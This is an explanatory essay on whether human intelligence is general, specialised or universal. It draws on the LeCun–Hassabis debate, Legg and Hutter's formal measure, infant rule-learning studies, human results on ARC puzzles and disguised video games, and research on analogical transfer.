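# Are Humans Generally Intelligent? The Breadth and Limits of Human Learning

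## What would it mean for human intelligence to be general, universal or specialised?

Human intelligence is people's capacity to learn, reason and solve problems. Researchers disagree about how broad it is. Some hold that people can learn almost any kind of task, and point to sciences and trades that our ancestors never practised. Others hold that evolution fitted the mind to a limited set of problems, which people mistake for the full range of possible problems. Psychologists and philosophers have long debated this, and AI researchers have joined them because many describe their goal as a machine with "general" intelligence and give humans as the example.

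In December 2025, two of the best-known AI researchers publicly disagreed about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, appeared on *EP20* of Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Allen Roush's podcast The Information Bottleneck on 15 December. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said, "There is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised, and that our sense of being general is an illusion. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that brains are "extremely general".

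At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, LeCun again called humans "extremely specialised", as Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv, 2026) gives the fullest statement of his side.

### Three claims about the human mind

*Specialised intelligence* is competence at a restricted set of tasks, such as those that mattered to an animal's survival. LeCun's claim on a podcast that humans have only this kind of intelligence is milder than it sounds. Goldfeder and colleagues grant people an "incredible ability to adapt and specialize", but only within the range of tasks that humans evolved to address. They argue that people cannot reach a high level at many tasks outside that range.

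*General intelligence* is the ability to learn and solve problems across a very wide range of domains, including ones for which the learner has no inborn skill. Hassabis, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares all hold that humans have it. Yudkowsky and Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, use game-playing programs to show that generality comes in degrees in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not even play checkers. The algorithms behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, were more general because they also worked for chess and Atari video games, but they could not fetch milk from the shop. Humans are far more general than either, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that human intelligence is not universal, because people cannot learn to do everything that is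 physically possible.

*Universal intelligence* is the ability to do well in every computable environment, not only the kinds found in our world. Nobody in this debate claims that people have it in practice. The physicist David Deutsch defends a form of universality in principle. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as "universal explainers" who could come to understand anything that can be understood.

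The labels overlap more than these definitions imply. Hassabis says that he is claiming generality, not universality, yet he supports the claim by remarking that brains are approximate Turing machines, able in theory to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues noticed that this is close to Deutsch's position, and they deny that humans have either universal intelligence or the kind Hassabis describes. It helps to separate two versions of his claim: that people learn very widely in their actual lives, and that they could learn anything computable if they had no limits on time, memory or data.

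### Compared with what?

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side compares humans with. Hassabis marvels that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could produce science and the 747. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans with other animals. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale dives miles below the sea, but humans have flown faster and gone deeper in vehicles they designed, even though our ancestors gained nothing from a talent for either. Mice can learn to find their way through a maze, but humans learn stranger and more complicated things and combine them better.

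Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people can handle only a "tiny sliver" of all possible problems. A species may cover almost none of that space and still learn far more than any other animal. In ordinary English "general" means wide-ranging, not unlimited (a general practitioner does not treat every disease), which favours Hassabis's use of the word. LeCun's warning still matters, since anyone who takes the human range for the full range will overlook what lies outside it, such as echolocation, which bats and dolphins use to find their way far better than humans can.

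LeCun's favourite example, that computers play chess far better than any person, fits neither comparison well. It concerns how well people can perform one task, not how many tasks they can learn.

### Doing a task and learning it

Someone who has never studied law cannot draft a sound contract today but may be able to in a few years. Whether we call that person capable depends on whether we count present skill or the capacity to acquire it. Goldfeder and colleagues find the same ambiguity in how people describe human intelligence as general. Sometimes people mean that an average educated adult can already do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving about and abstract thinking. At other times they mean that human intelligence can specialise in any given task, such as medicine, plumbing or advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues reject both as grounds for calling humans general,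 but they regard the idea of specialising as closer to their own.

Yudkowsky and Soares also emphasise learning, and illustrate it with two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies the map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic and even lay out streets for another town. LeCun would probably agree that learning matters, since at the February summit he called adaptability the hallmark of true intelligence. The two camps disagree about how far human learning reaches. The distinction between having particular skills and being able to learn also matters for machines. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, judged in May 2026 that current models were strong at code and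 mathematics but still could not learn from experience.

How good a learner looks also depends on how long the test lasts. A short test mostly measures what an agent can already do. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, imagine an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points in every round and sticks with it. A second agent explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2 points, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds, the first agent has about 90 points and the second has 36. After 1,000 rounds, the second leads by 936 to 900.

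### Computability and the shortest program

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply equally to a human, a dog and a chess program. They reduced many informal definitions to one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned it into a formula. Understanding the formula requires some theory of computation.

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that captures what it is to follow a procedure. The *Turing machine* has an endless tape of squares, each blank or marked with a symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. A finite table of rules determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which internal state the machine enters next, based on the current state and the symbol under the head. To add one to a binary number, the head starts at the right-hand end. If it reads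 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. This turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

A problem is *computable* if some Turing machine always stops with the right answer. Many problems are not computable. For example, no Turing machine can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. Turing also showed that one machine, now called a *universal Turing machine*, can imitate any other if it first reads a description of that machine from its tape. Computer scientists call any system with the same power *Turing-complete*. A laptop would be Turing-complete if it had unlimited memory. These definitions set no time limit, so a problem can be computable even if solving it would take billions of years.

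The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string on a chosen universal machine. Legg and Hutter give the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has low complexity because a short program can print them all with a loop. A long record of coin tosses, by contrast, almost never has a description much shorter than itself. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. No general method exists for computing K, because a search for the shortest program would have to run candidates that may never stop, with no sure way to tell which those are.

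### Legg and Hutter's measure

In Legg and Hutter's setting an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one. An intelligent player who notices after some rounds that the coins are biased will change the guess. The *universal intelligence* of an agent is then

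Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in E.

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule that takes the history of the game so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. A program qualifies, and so does a person pressing buttons.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. The goal sits inside the environment, because the environment fixes when rewards come.
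- E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. Chance may play a part in them. A particular run of coin tosses is typically not computable, but the probabilities that describe the coin are.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over all the ways the game might go. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, roughly the length of the shortest program that describes it, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that follows. Each extra bit of program halves the weight.
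- Σ stands for adding up the results, and Υ (upsilon) is the total.

The environments must be weighted unequally, because equal weights over infinitely many of them would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. For example, people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A polynomial also fits those four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test.

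Two environments show the effect. In a simple one, the agent can go up or down and earns a reward whenever its action differs from its last one. The complex one is chess. Nobody knows the exact complexity of either, but suppose the shortest program for the simple game is 20 bits long and the shortest for chess is 1,000 bits. The simple game then has a weight of 2^(−20), about one in a million. Chess has a weight of 2^(−1000), a decimal point followed by about 300 zeros before the first nonzero digit. A flawless chess player that can do nothing else therefore has a score very close to zero. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation. Even that learner fails at the simple game, because it keeps no record of its last move. A version that remembers two moves back succeeds and scores higher.

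Complexity in this sense differs from difficulty. An environment can have an intricate structure and still be trivially easy because the agent receives the full reward whatever it does.

Legg and Hutter expected humans to do well in extremely simple environments but would not guess how they would do in complex ones. They wrote that much of the brain processes signals from the human sense organs and is "quite specialised", so some machine learning algorithms might score as well or better. The founding paper on universal intelligence therefore offers some support for LeCun's view that human intelligence is specialised.

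The measure gives "universal" an exact meaning, but its scores are hard to use. The highest possible score belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI, which no computer can run, and K itself cannot be computed. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward". The choice of reference machine is another weakness. Switching to another universal machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any complexity, and Legg and Hutter consider that number small for reasonable machines. Ten extra bits are negligible for a trillion-digit string, but they change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Because most of the total weight belongs to environments with short programs, the ranking of two agents may depend on the machine.

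*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the weighting's appeal to Occam's razor. Goldfeder and colleagues object that no finite system could perform well across such a large set of environments, and that the definition stresses ability over adaptability. The first objection counts against universal intelligence as an engineering goal, though a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top of it. The second seems too strong, because the agent starts without knowing which environment it is in and so has to earn most of its reward by learning.

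No formula defines "general" intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares say an intelligence is more general if it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments, but they admit that they cannot quantify this.

### What would count as evidence

If humans are specialised, they should quickly learn tasks that resemble what their ancestors had to do. On equally simple tasks that do not, they should improve slowly or stop improving at a low level, however long they practise. Losing to a chess program does not establish this pattern, since a learner can be broad but mediocre. If people easily master arbitrary rules with no bearing on survival, that would count against the claim. Its defenders have to say in advance which tasks belong to the evolved range, because if they add every new skill once someone learns it, no observation could prove them wrong.

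Generality comes in degrees, so the evidence for it has to be comparative. Human intelligence would look general if people could learn many more kinds of unfamiliar task than other animals, from less experience, and use what they know in one field to make progress in another. The case would be weaker if human skills turned out to be separate, each useless outside its own field. The g factor, which summarises the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others, is only indirect evidence because it describes differences between people, not the breadth they share. Aircraft and cities also need care as evidence, because they are the work of many people over generations and don't directly show how much one person can learn.

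LeCun objects to all such lists of achievements. At the February summit, he said people think they are general because they can only imagine problems they can understand. If so, the lists are biased samples. The remedy is to choose tasks without relying on human interests, for example by having a program generate rules at random, and then test how many of those tasks people can learn.

A single simple environment in which no human does well would refute universality in practice, and such environments are easy to make. For example, a few lines of code can display a million random digits and then reward a person for reciting them. This does not refute Deutsch's universality in principle, because a person with paper can write the digits down. Only a concept that no human could form, with any amount of time and paper, would refute it. Philosophers call this inability *cognitive closure*. Nobody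 could give an example of such a concept, because stating and grasping it would show that a human can form it. The dispute over Deutsch's claim therefore depends far more on argument than on experiment.

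## Can ordinary people learn rules they have never met before?

Experiments are more useful for testing whether people learn very widely in their actual lives. A researcher can give someone a task with an unfamiliar rule and no instructions, then see whether they work out the rule. Psychologists have tried this with infants and adults, and AI researchers have gathered a lot of human data to compare with their programs.

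### Infants and invented syllables

In 1999, Gary Marcus and three colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants could pick up an abstract pattern in two minutes. According to *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026), each infant heard a stream of three-syllable sequences in one pattern, either ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). Marcus's team then played sequences of new syllables, some in the familiar pattern and some in the other. An infant who was used to ABA, for example, heard both "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Infants often attend longer to something unexpected, and 15 of the 16 listened longer to the unfamiliar pattern. The average difference was 40%. Memory for particular sounds could not explain the difference, because every syllable in the test was new.

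Marcus's team then checked two simpler explanations. In the original recordings, the ABA sequences happened to have a pattern of voiced and unvoiced consonants. The researchers chose new syllables without that consonant pattern, and 15 of 16 infants still listened longer to the unfamiliar sequences. Next they compared AAB with ABB. In both, a syllable comes twice in a row, so an infant who noticed only the repetition could not tell them apart. All 16 infants listened longer to the unfamiliar pattern.

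Researchers disagreed about what the infants had learned. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that it was an "algebraic" rule, in which A and B are variables that any syllable can fill. They also argued that simple recurrent networks, a kind of neural network that learns from sequences, could not learn such a rule because they cannot represent variables. Several groups responded by building neural networks that reproduced the results. Alhama and Zuidema (2019) reviewed the long dispute that followed in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, and Visser and colleagues consider it unresolved.

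Infants might instead tell ABA, ABB and AAB apart just by detecting repetition, which would be closer to a specialised skill than to general rule learning. All three patterns involve repetition, and humans and some other animals seem to be especially sensitive to it. Results with other materials fit this explanation. *Learning non-adjacent rules and non-adjacent dependencies from human actions in 9-month-old infants* summarises experiments in which 7.5-month-olds showed no sign of learning the patterns from non-speech sounds unless they had first heard them in speech. Infants of 8 and 11 months showed no sign of learning ABA from sequences of shapes.

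Later studies cast doubt on whether infants reliably show the effect. Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew‐Williams (2018), in *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, combined 63 experiments on 1,318 infants and found an average effect of about 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 to 1.19 in Marcus's three experiments. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, repeated one of Marcus's experiments as closely as they could, using the original recordings with 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories, and found no evidence of learning.

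Visser and colleagues ran a much larger test, in which 30 laboratories in 16 countries tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months, using new recordings designed to suit many languages. After exclusions, 650 remained. In the first trial, infants looked for an average of 7.3 seconds when the pattern was familiar and 7.7 seconds when it was not, but by the last trial they looked longer when it was familiar. Overall, the data were about 30 times more probable if infants had no preference than if they had one. Only one of the 31 samples showed an effect, and neither the infants' age nor the method of measuring their attention made a difference.

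An infant can notice a change without looking longer at it, so the null result does not prove that the infants learned nothing. Two follow-up projects use pupil size and brain activity to test for signs of learning. For now, the infant experiments are weak evidence that people start life with a general ability to learn rules.

### Puzzles with a few examples

Adults are easier to test because they can produce an answer. In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, published a set of visual puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out that rule and apply it to a new grid. The small puzzle below works the same way. Dots stand for black squares and letters for colours.

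```
Example 1              Example 2              Test

B . .      B . .       . . .      . . .       G . .      ? ? ?
. . .  ->  B . .       . . R  ->  . . R       . . Y  ->  ? ? ?
. . .      B . .       . . .      . . R       . . .      ? ? ?
```

Several rules fit Example 1. The blue square might fill its whole column, or the left-hand column might always take the colour. Example 2 rules out both, because the colour appears on the right and the square above the red one stays black. Both examples fit the rule that a colour runs down to the bottom edge, like dripping paint. The test grid has two coloured squares instead of one, so the solver must also assume that each colour runs down separately. In the answer, green fills the left-hand column and yellow fills the lower two squares of the right-hand column.

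Real ARC puzzles are harder. The grids can be as large as 30 by 30 with ten colours, and every puzzle has its own rule. The solver has to draw the answer, so a lucky guess is very unlikely.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 people aged 18 to 77, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The study covered all 800 of the original public puzzles, but most participants received only five, chosen at random. They had three attempts at each puzzle and were told only whether an attempt was right or wrong. On average, participants solved 76.2% of the 400 training puzzles and 64.2% of the 400 harder evaluation puzzles. They solved 59.9% and 47.8% on the first attempt, so being told that an answer was wrong helped many people find a better rule.

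Individual results varied widely around those averages. About a third of the people who tried evaluation puzzles solved every one they saw, while one in six solved none. The averages are somewhat uncertain because about a quarter of the evaluation group left before finishing. The average would have been 55.9% if all the missing answers had been wrong and 68.9% if all had been right.

LeGris and colleagues also report that 790 of the 800 puzzles were solved by at least one person. This figure doesn't measure how well a typical person does, because about ten people tried each puzzle. If only three in ten people can solve a puzzle, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so at least one will solve it about 97% of the time. Almost every puzzle in a set can therefore have at least one solver even if a typical person fails most of them. The ten unsolved puzzles may also be within human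 ability, since an eleventh person might have solved them.

The same distinction matters for the harder set, ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports on 407 people with varied jobs and puzzle experience, who worked alone at computers in a conference room. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. They succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, though many of the puzzles they tried were left out of the final set. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on these tests, gives an average score of 60% and a success rate of about 75% among those who attempted a given task.

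The survey also misleadingly credits "expert panels" with solving 100% of the tasks. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, the organisation behind the later tests, describes the participants as untrained. The 100% means that for every task, some of these people found the answer. No individual or panel is known to have solved them all.

### Games without instructions

Unlike earlier ARC puzzles, ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation released in March 2026, requires players to work out the goal for themselves. Each test is a small video game on a 64 by 64 grid, with at least six levels, played with a few keys and sometimes a mouse click. Players get no instructions. In one public game, for example, gravity can pull upwards and clicking on a green support removes it. The screen changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

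The Foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. Each person got one attempt at a game and was prompted to stop after 20 minutes, with a limit of 30. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes, which included learning what the keys did, working out how to win and finishing every level.

*ARC-AGI-3* states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this does not mean that most people can. The Foundation included a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level, and it sent games that failed this test back to their developers for changes. The 100% is therefore a result of how the Foundation chose the games. Six or more people solved many of the games, but the Foundation gives no average success rate. Its standard for human efficiency also leaves out anyone who did not finish the level. LeGris and colleagues provide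 better evidence of ordinary ability because they kept every puzzle in their data, including those that nobody solved.

For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud while they played the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. The dataset contains only successful runs, 144 in total by 64 paid online participants, so it can show how people succeed but can't be used to estimate how often they do. In about a quarter of the runs, players compared something in the game to something they knew from outside it. One player thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when it did not work. When players acted to gather information, they were testing a particular guess about half the time. In another 41% of cases, they had no guess and wanted to see what would happen.

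Players usually had to learn the rules from what happened on the screen. They recognised only 4% of the games' mechanisms before seeing them operate. The researchers counted 1,002 failed attempts to reach a goal or subgoal, and players recovered from 916 of them. Their understanding was often rough but good enough to act on. For example, one player worked out that an enemy followed her path and planned to lure it on a detour, though she didn't know how far behind it would stay.

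Liu and colleagues cite *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), by Pedro Tsividis and colleagues, as evidence that people also learn new commercial video games within minutes. But these games are full of familiar things. A player who sees a ladder, a key and a locked door already knows most of what to do. To find out how much this knowledge speeds up learning, an experimenter has to test people on games where it doesn't help.

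### The disguised game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, changed how a game looked without changing its structure. They first used a small game in which a robot has to climb ladders to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute on average, with about 3,000 key inputs. Another forty played a version with unfamiliar textures in place of the recognisable pictures, and needed about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A learning program that started with no knowledge of the world needed about 4 million inputs for either version.

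For the main experiment, the researchers built a larger game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They then disguised the game in several ways. A separate group of 120 online workers played each version for up to 30 minutes, without being told anything about the goal.

| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
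|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the pictures of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space has textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead (for example, coins and ice cream stand for dangers) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textures fill empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
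| Decoy blocks cover the platforms and hide the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Visual disguises remove all these clues at once | about 20 | about 40 |

The last version took people about eleven times as long as the original, and their movements became almost random. This figure probably understates the difficulty. So many players gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many who did complete the game said they could finish only by memorising it.

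Specific knowledge helped a good deal. When people could see a key and a door, nearly all of them fetched the key first, but only 42 of 120 did when both were plain blocks. Two more general assumptions mattered more. The first is that distinct objects are worth investigating. Plain blocks still stand out from the background, so players knew where to go even if they did not know what they would find. When decoys hid the blocks, the average time rose from 4.3 to 7.7 minutes. The second is that things that look alike behave alike, which lets a player who has climbed one ladder recognise the rest. Without that clue, the average time rose from 4.7 to 7.6 minutes.

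Physical and motor habits mattered less in this game. When the researchers turned the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversed the arrow keys, people took about three minutes.

Clutter and poor visibility seem unlikely to explain most of the human slowdown on the disguised versions. Dubey and colleagues checked this by running a learning program on disguised versions of the small game. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the places where the player could stand and climb did not significantly affect the program's performance. Removing visual similarity nearly doubled the number of inputs it needed, possibly because its neural network already treated similar patterns alike. The larger game could not be checked this way because it was too hard for the program to play.

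The assumptions that make people fast can also mislead them. In another simple game, Dubey and colleagues placed rewards in hidden locations and a princess in plain view. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Core knowledge

Many developmental psychologists think some of these assumptions appear in early infancy. They call these early expectations about objects, agents, number and space *core knowledge*. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, describes it as knowledge that we are born with or are "hardwired to acquire quickly after birth". He quotes the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler, who proposed four core knowledge systems and a possible fifth for representing social partners.

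The expectation about objects fits the disguised game best. According to research reviewed by Dubey and colleagues, two-month-olds already expect an object to move as a connected whole with definite boundaries. Infants begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, and they recognize particular objects quickly and accurately at 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues noticed that the earlier an assumption appears in childhood, the more its removal slowed adults down in their experiments.

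The match is suggestive, but it rests on a few assumptions and one game, whose designers chose how thoroughly to disguise each assumption. Some of what players used was also not core knowledge. Children have to learn what keys and ladders are for, and the idea that similar things behave alike is not one of Spelke and Kinzler's systems. Some of the infant research is also less secure than it once seemed. Visser and colleagues note that another large replication project has challenged a well-known finding about how infants judge those who help or hinder others.

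Core knowledge also limits what the ARC results can prove, because Chollet and the Foundation designed their tests to require nothing else. ARC-AGI-3 games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, but they have objects that persist, collide and fall, and some that pursue goals. The rules are new to the player but built from familiar parts. People's success is good evidence that they can combine such parts in new ways, but much weaker evidence that they can learn rules with no objects, no spatial layout and no useful similarities to what they already know.

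### Does reliance on prior knowledge make people specialised?

A universally intelligent agent would have to do well whatever the game looked like, and people do not. Dubey and colleagues struggled to finish their own fully disguised game when they also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. This is strong evidence against universality in practice, but not against Deutsch's universality in principle, which allows for slow learning.

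The case against generality is weaker. People can be generally intelligent without learning everything equally fast or starting with an empty mind. Any learner needs some *inductive bias*, the assumptions that lead it to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. Its generality depends on how widely those assumptions apply. Unlike an instinctive fear of snakes, the assumption that similar things behave alike is useful in many areas, including cooking, chemistry and computer games.

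Those who consider humans specialised could reply that every task in these experiments falls within the range evolution prepared us for, since each is made of shapes in space. The disguised game gives this view some support, because people learned it much more slowly as it became less like the world they know. The choice of tasks does too, because people designed all the puzzles and games, and the Foundation discarded those that too few people could solve. But if the evolved range includes any new rule about objects that move, touch or resemble each other, it also covers ARC puzzles and video games that no ancestor ever saw. A mind specialised for a range that wide is hard to distinguish from what Hassabis calls a general one.

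## How far do people carry what they know from one subject to another?

Some players in the ARC-AGI-3 study got ideas from games they already knew, such as Mario. When learning one thing helps with another, psychologists call it *transfer*. In *near transfer* the two tasks are similar, as when a violinist takes up the viola. In *far transfer* they look very different. It would be far transfer, for example, if chess lessons improved a child's reading. A lack of transfer would weaken the case that human intelligence is general.

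To study transfer, researchers have either given people the solution to one problem and checked whether they used it on another, or had them practise a skill for weeks or months and then tested them on something else. A person usually has to draw an analogy to reuse an old solution on a new problem.

### How an analogy works

An analogy compares two situations that share a pattern of relations, even if the things in them have little in common. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) explained how people understand analogies, and researchers now broadly accept the core of her account. She calls the familiar situation the *base* and the situation it helps explain the *target*. An *attribute* belongs to a single object (the coffee is brown). A *relation* connects two or more objects (the coffee is hotter than the ice). A *higher-order relation* connects other relations, as when one causes another.

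Suppose a student understands how water flows and wants to understand how heat flows. In the familiar case, called the base, a pipe joins a wide beaker to a narrow vial. Water flows through the pipe into the vial because the pressure is greater in the beaker. In the new case, called the target, a metal bar runs from a cup of hot coffee to an ice cube. The student knows that the coffee is hotter than the ice and that heat flows along the bar, but doesn't know why the heat flows.

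1. **Align the relations.** The greater pressure in the beaker lines up with the higher temperature of the coffee, and the flow of water lines up with the flow of heat. This pairs the objects by the parts they play: beaker with coffee, vial with ice cube, pipe with bar, and water with heat.
2. **Discard the attributes.** Water and coffee are both liquids with a flat surface, which tempts the student to pair them. But the coffee plays the part of the beaker, and the likeness between the two liquids explains nothing.
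3. **Prefer connected relations.** The beaker is also wider than the vial. That is a relation, but nothing else in the student's description depends on it. The pressure difference belongs to a chain of cause and effect, so the student keeps it and drops the width. Gentner calls this preference *systematicity*.
4. **Project an inference.** In the base, the pressure difference causes the flow. The student carries this missing link across and infers that the temperature difference causes heat to flow.

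The inference is only a guess, so the student still has to check it. This one is right, but a student who also inferred that heat is a fluid would be wrong, as many eighteenth-century chemists were.

Systematicity explains why people use some relations and ignore others that seem equally good. When students hear that an atom is like the solar system, they infer that the nucleus is more massive than the electron, as the sun is more massive than a planet. They don't infer that the nucleus is hotter, though the sun is also hotter than a planet. Mass is tied to the rest of the system because the sun would revolve around the planet if the planet were heavier. Temperature has no such connection to the orbits. Counting shared features would not explain why people prefer some relations to others. Gentner points out that "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to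 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

None of these steps depends on the subject, so in principle a person could use them to connect any two fields. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) writes that critics have argued that analogies about causes need different processing from mathematical or visual ones, but that she and others find the same pattern of inferences in all three. Either way, the student in the example had been told that heat is like water, and people seldom get that kind of help outside a classroom.

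### The fortress and the tumour

The psychologist Karl Duncker devised a problem about a doctor whose patient has a stomach tumour. Surgery is impossible. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. One good solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions at the same time, so that they are strong only where they meet.

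Gick and Holyoak wrote a story with nearly the same structure for *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980). A general wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, but they all have mines that a large force would set off and a small group would not. The general divides his army into small groups and sends them down different roads, so that they all reach the fortress at the same time.

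Only 4 of 50 students who read no story thought of using rays from several directions. Another 47 students read about the fortress and were told that the story might give them hints. Of these, 76% found at least the main part of the solution.

Those students knew which story to use. In a later experiment, 27 people memorised three stories, including the one about the fortress, thinking it was a test of recall. They then tried the tumour problem. The researchers told 12 of them that one of the stories might contain a hint, but not which one or how it would help. The other 15 got no such advice. In a further experiment, 17 people memorised only the fortress story and tried the problem twice, before and after being told that the story might help.

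| What people had been given | How many found the solution |
|---|---|
| No story | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Three stories, no hint | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Three stories and a hint | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Fortress story only, before the hint | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Fortress story only, after the hint | 13 of 17 (76%) |

Even 20% may be too high, because two of the three people who succeeded without a hint gave incomplete solutions and said they had not thought of using the stories.

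The groups were small, and the difference between 20% and 41% could be chance. The effect of the hint is much better established. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, report that typically about 10% of people in this research solve the problem with no story, 30% with the story, and 75% with the story and a hint. Since about 10% would have solved it anyway, they estimate that only about 20% noticed the analogy and used it without a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison for a dissertation, *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, and also found that a hint helped significantly.

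The gap arose because the fortress story did not come to mind when it was useful, even though people remembered it and could apply it. Those with and without a hint recalled the story about equally well, averaging 32 and 34 of its 43 points. They could also work out the analogy, since nearly everyone who received a hint succeeded, and the hint did not explain it. A test that gives people a problem and counts the solutions will therefore understate what they can do with what they know.

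People given the hint did more than copy the general. Gick and Holyoak wrote another version in which he still sends small groups down many roads, but to put on a parade that the whole country can see. The proportion who solved the tumour problem fell from 76% with the attack story to 49% with the parade story. This fits Gentner's account, because the parade story lacks the relations between the goal, the obstacle and the solution that the attack story shares with the tumour problem.

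Analogies can also mislead people. When Gick and Holyoak asked students to devise their own plans for the general, 24 suggested sending small groups one after another down the same road. Ten of those 24 then suggested spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with only 3 of the other 21 students. This treatment would harm the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. In another experiment, students who had read about the fortress thought of fewer alternative ideas than those who had read nothing.

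### What brings the right example to mind

People notice an analogy much more readily when the two problems look alike. Holyoak and Koh tested students 3 to 7 days after their psychology class had discussed the tumour problem. In the new problem, a physicist has to mend the filament inside a sealed and expensive lightbulb with a laser, but a beam strong enough to do so would break the glass. Without being told of any connection, 17 of the 21 students (81%) thought of using several weak beams, compared with 1 of 10 students whose textbook did not cover the tumour problem. A laser is much more like an X-ray than an army is, and that resemblance seems to have reminded them of the earlier problem.

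A problem's resemblance to a familiar one helps people remember the earlier solution, but it doesn't make that solution any more valid. The new problem may need a different answer, and people may already know the answer to a problem that looks unfamiliar.

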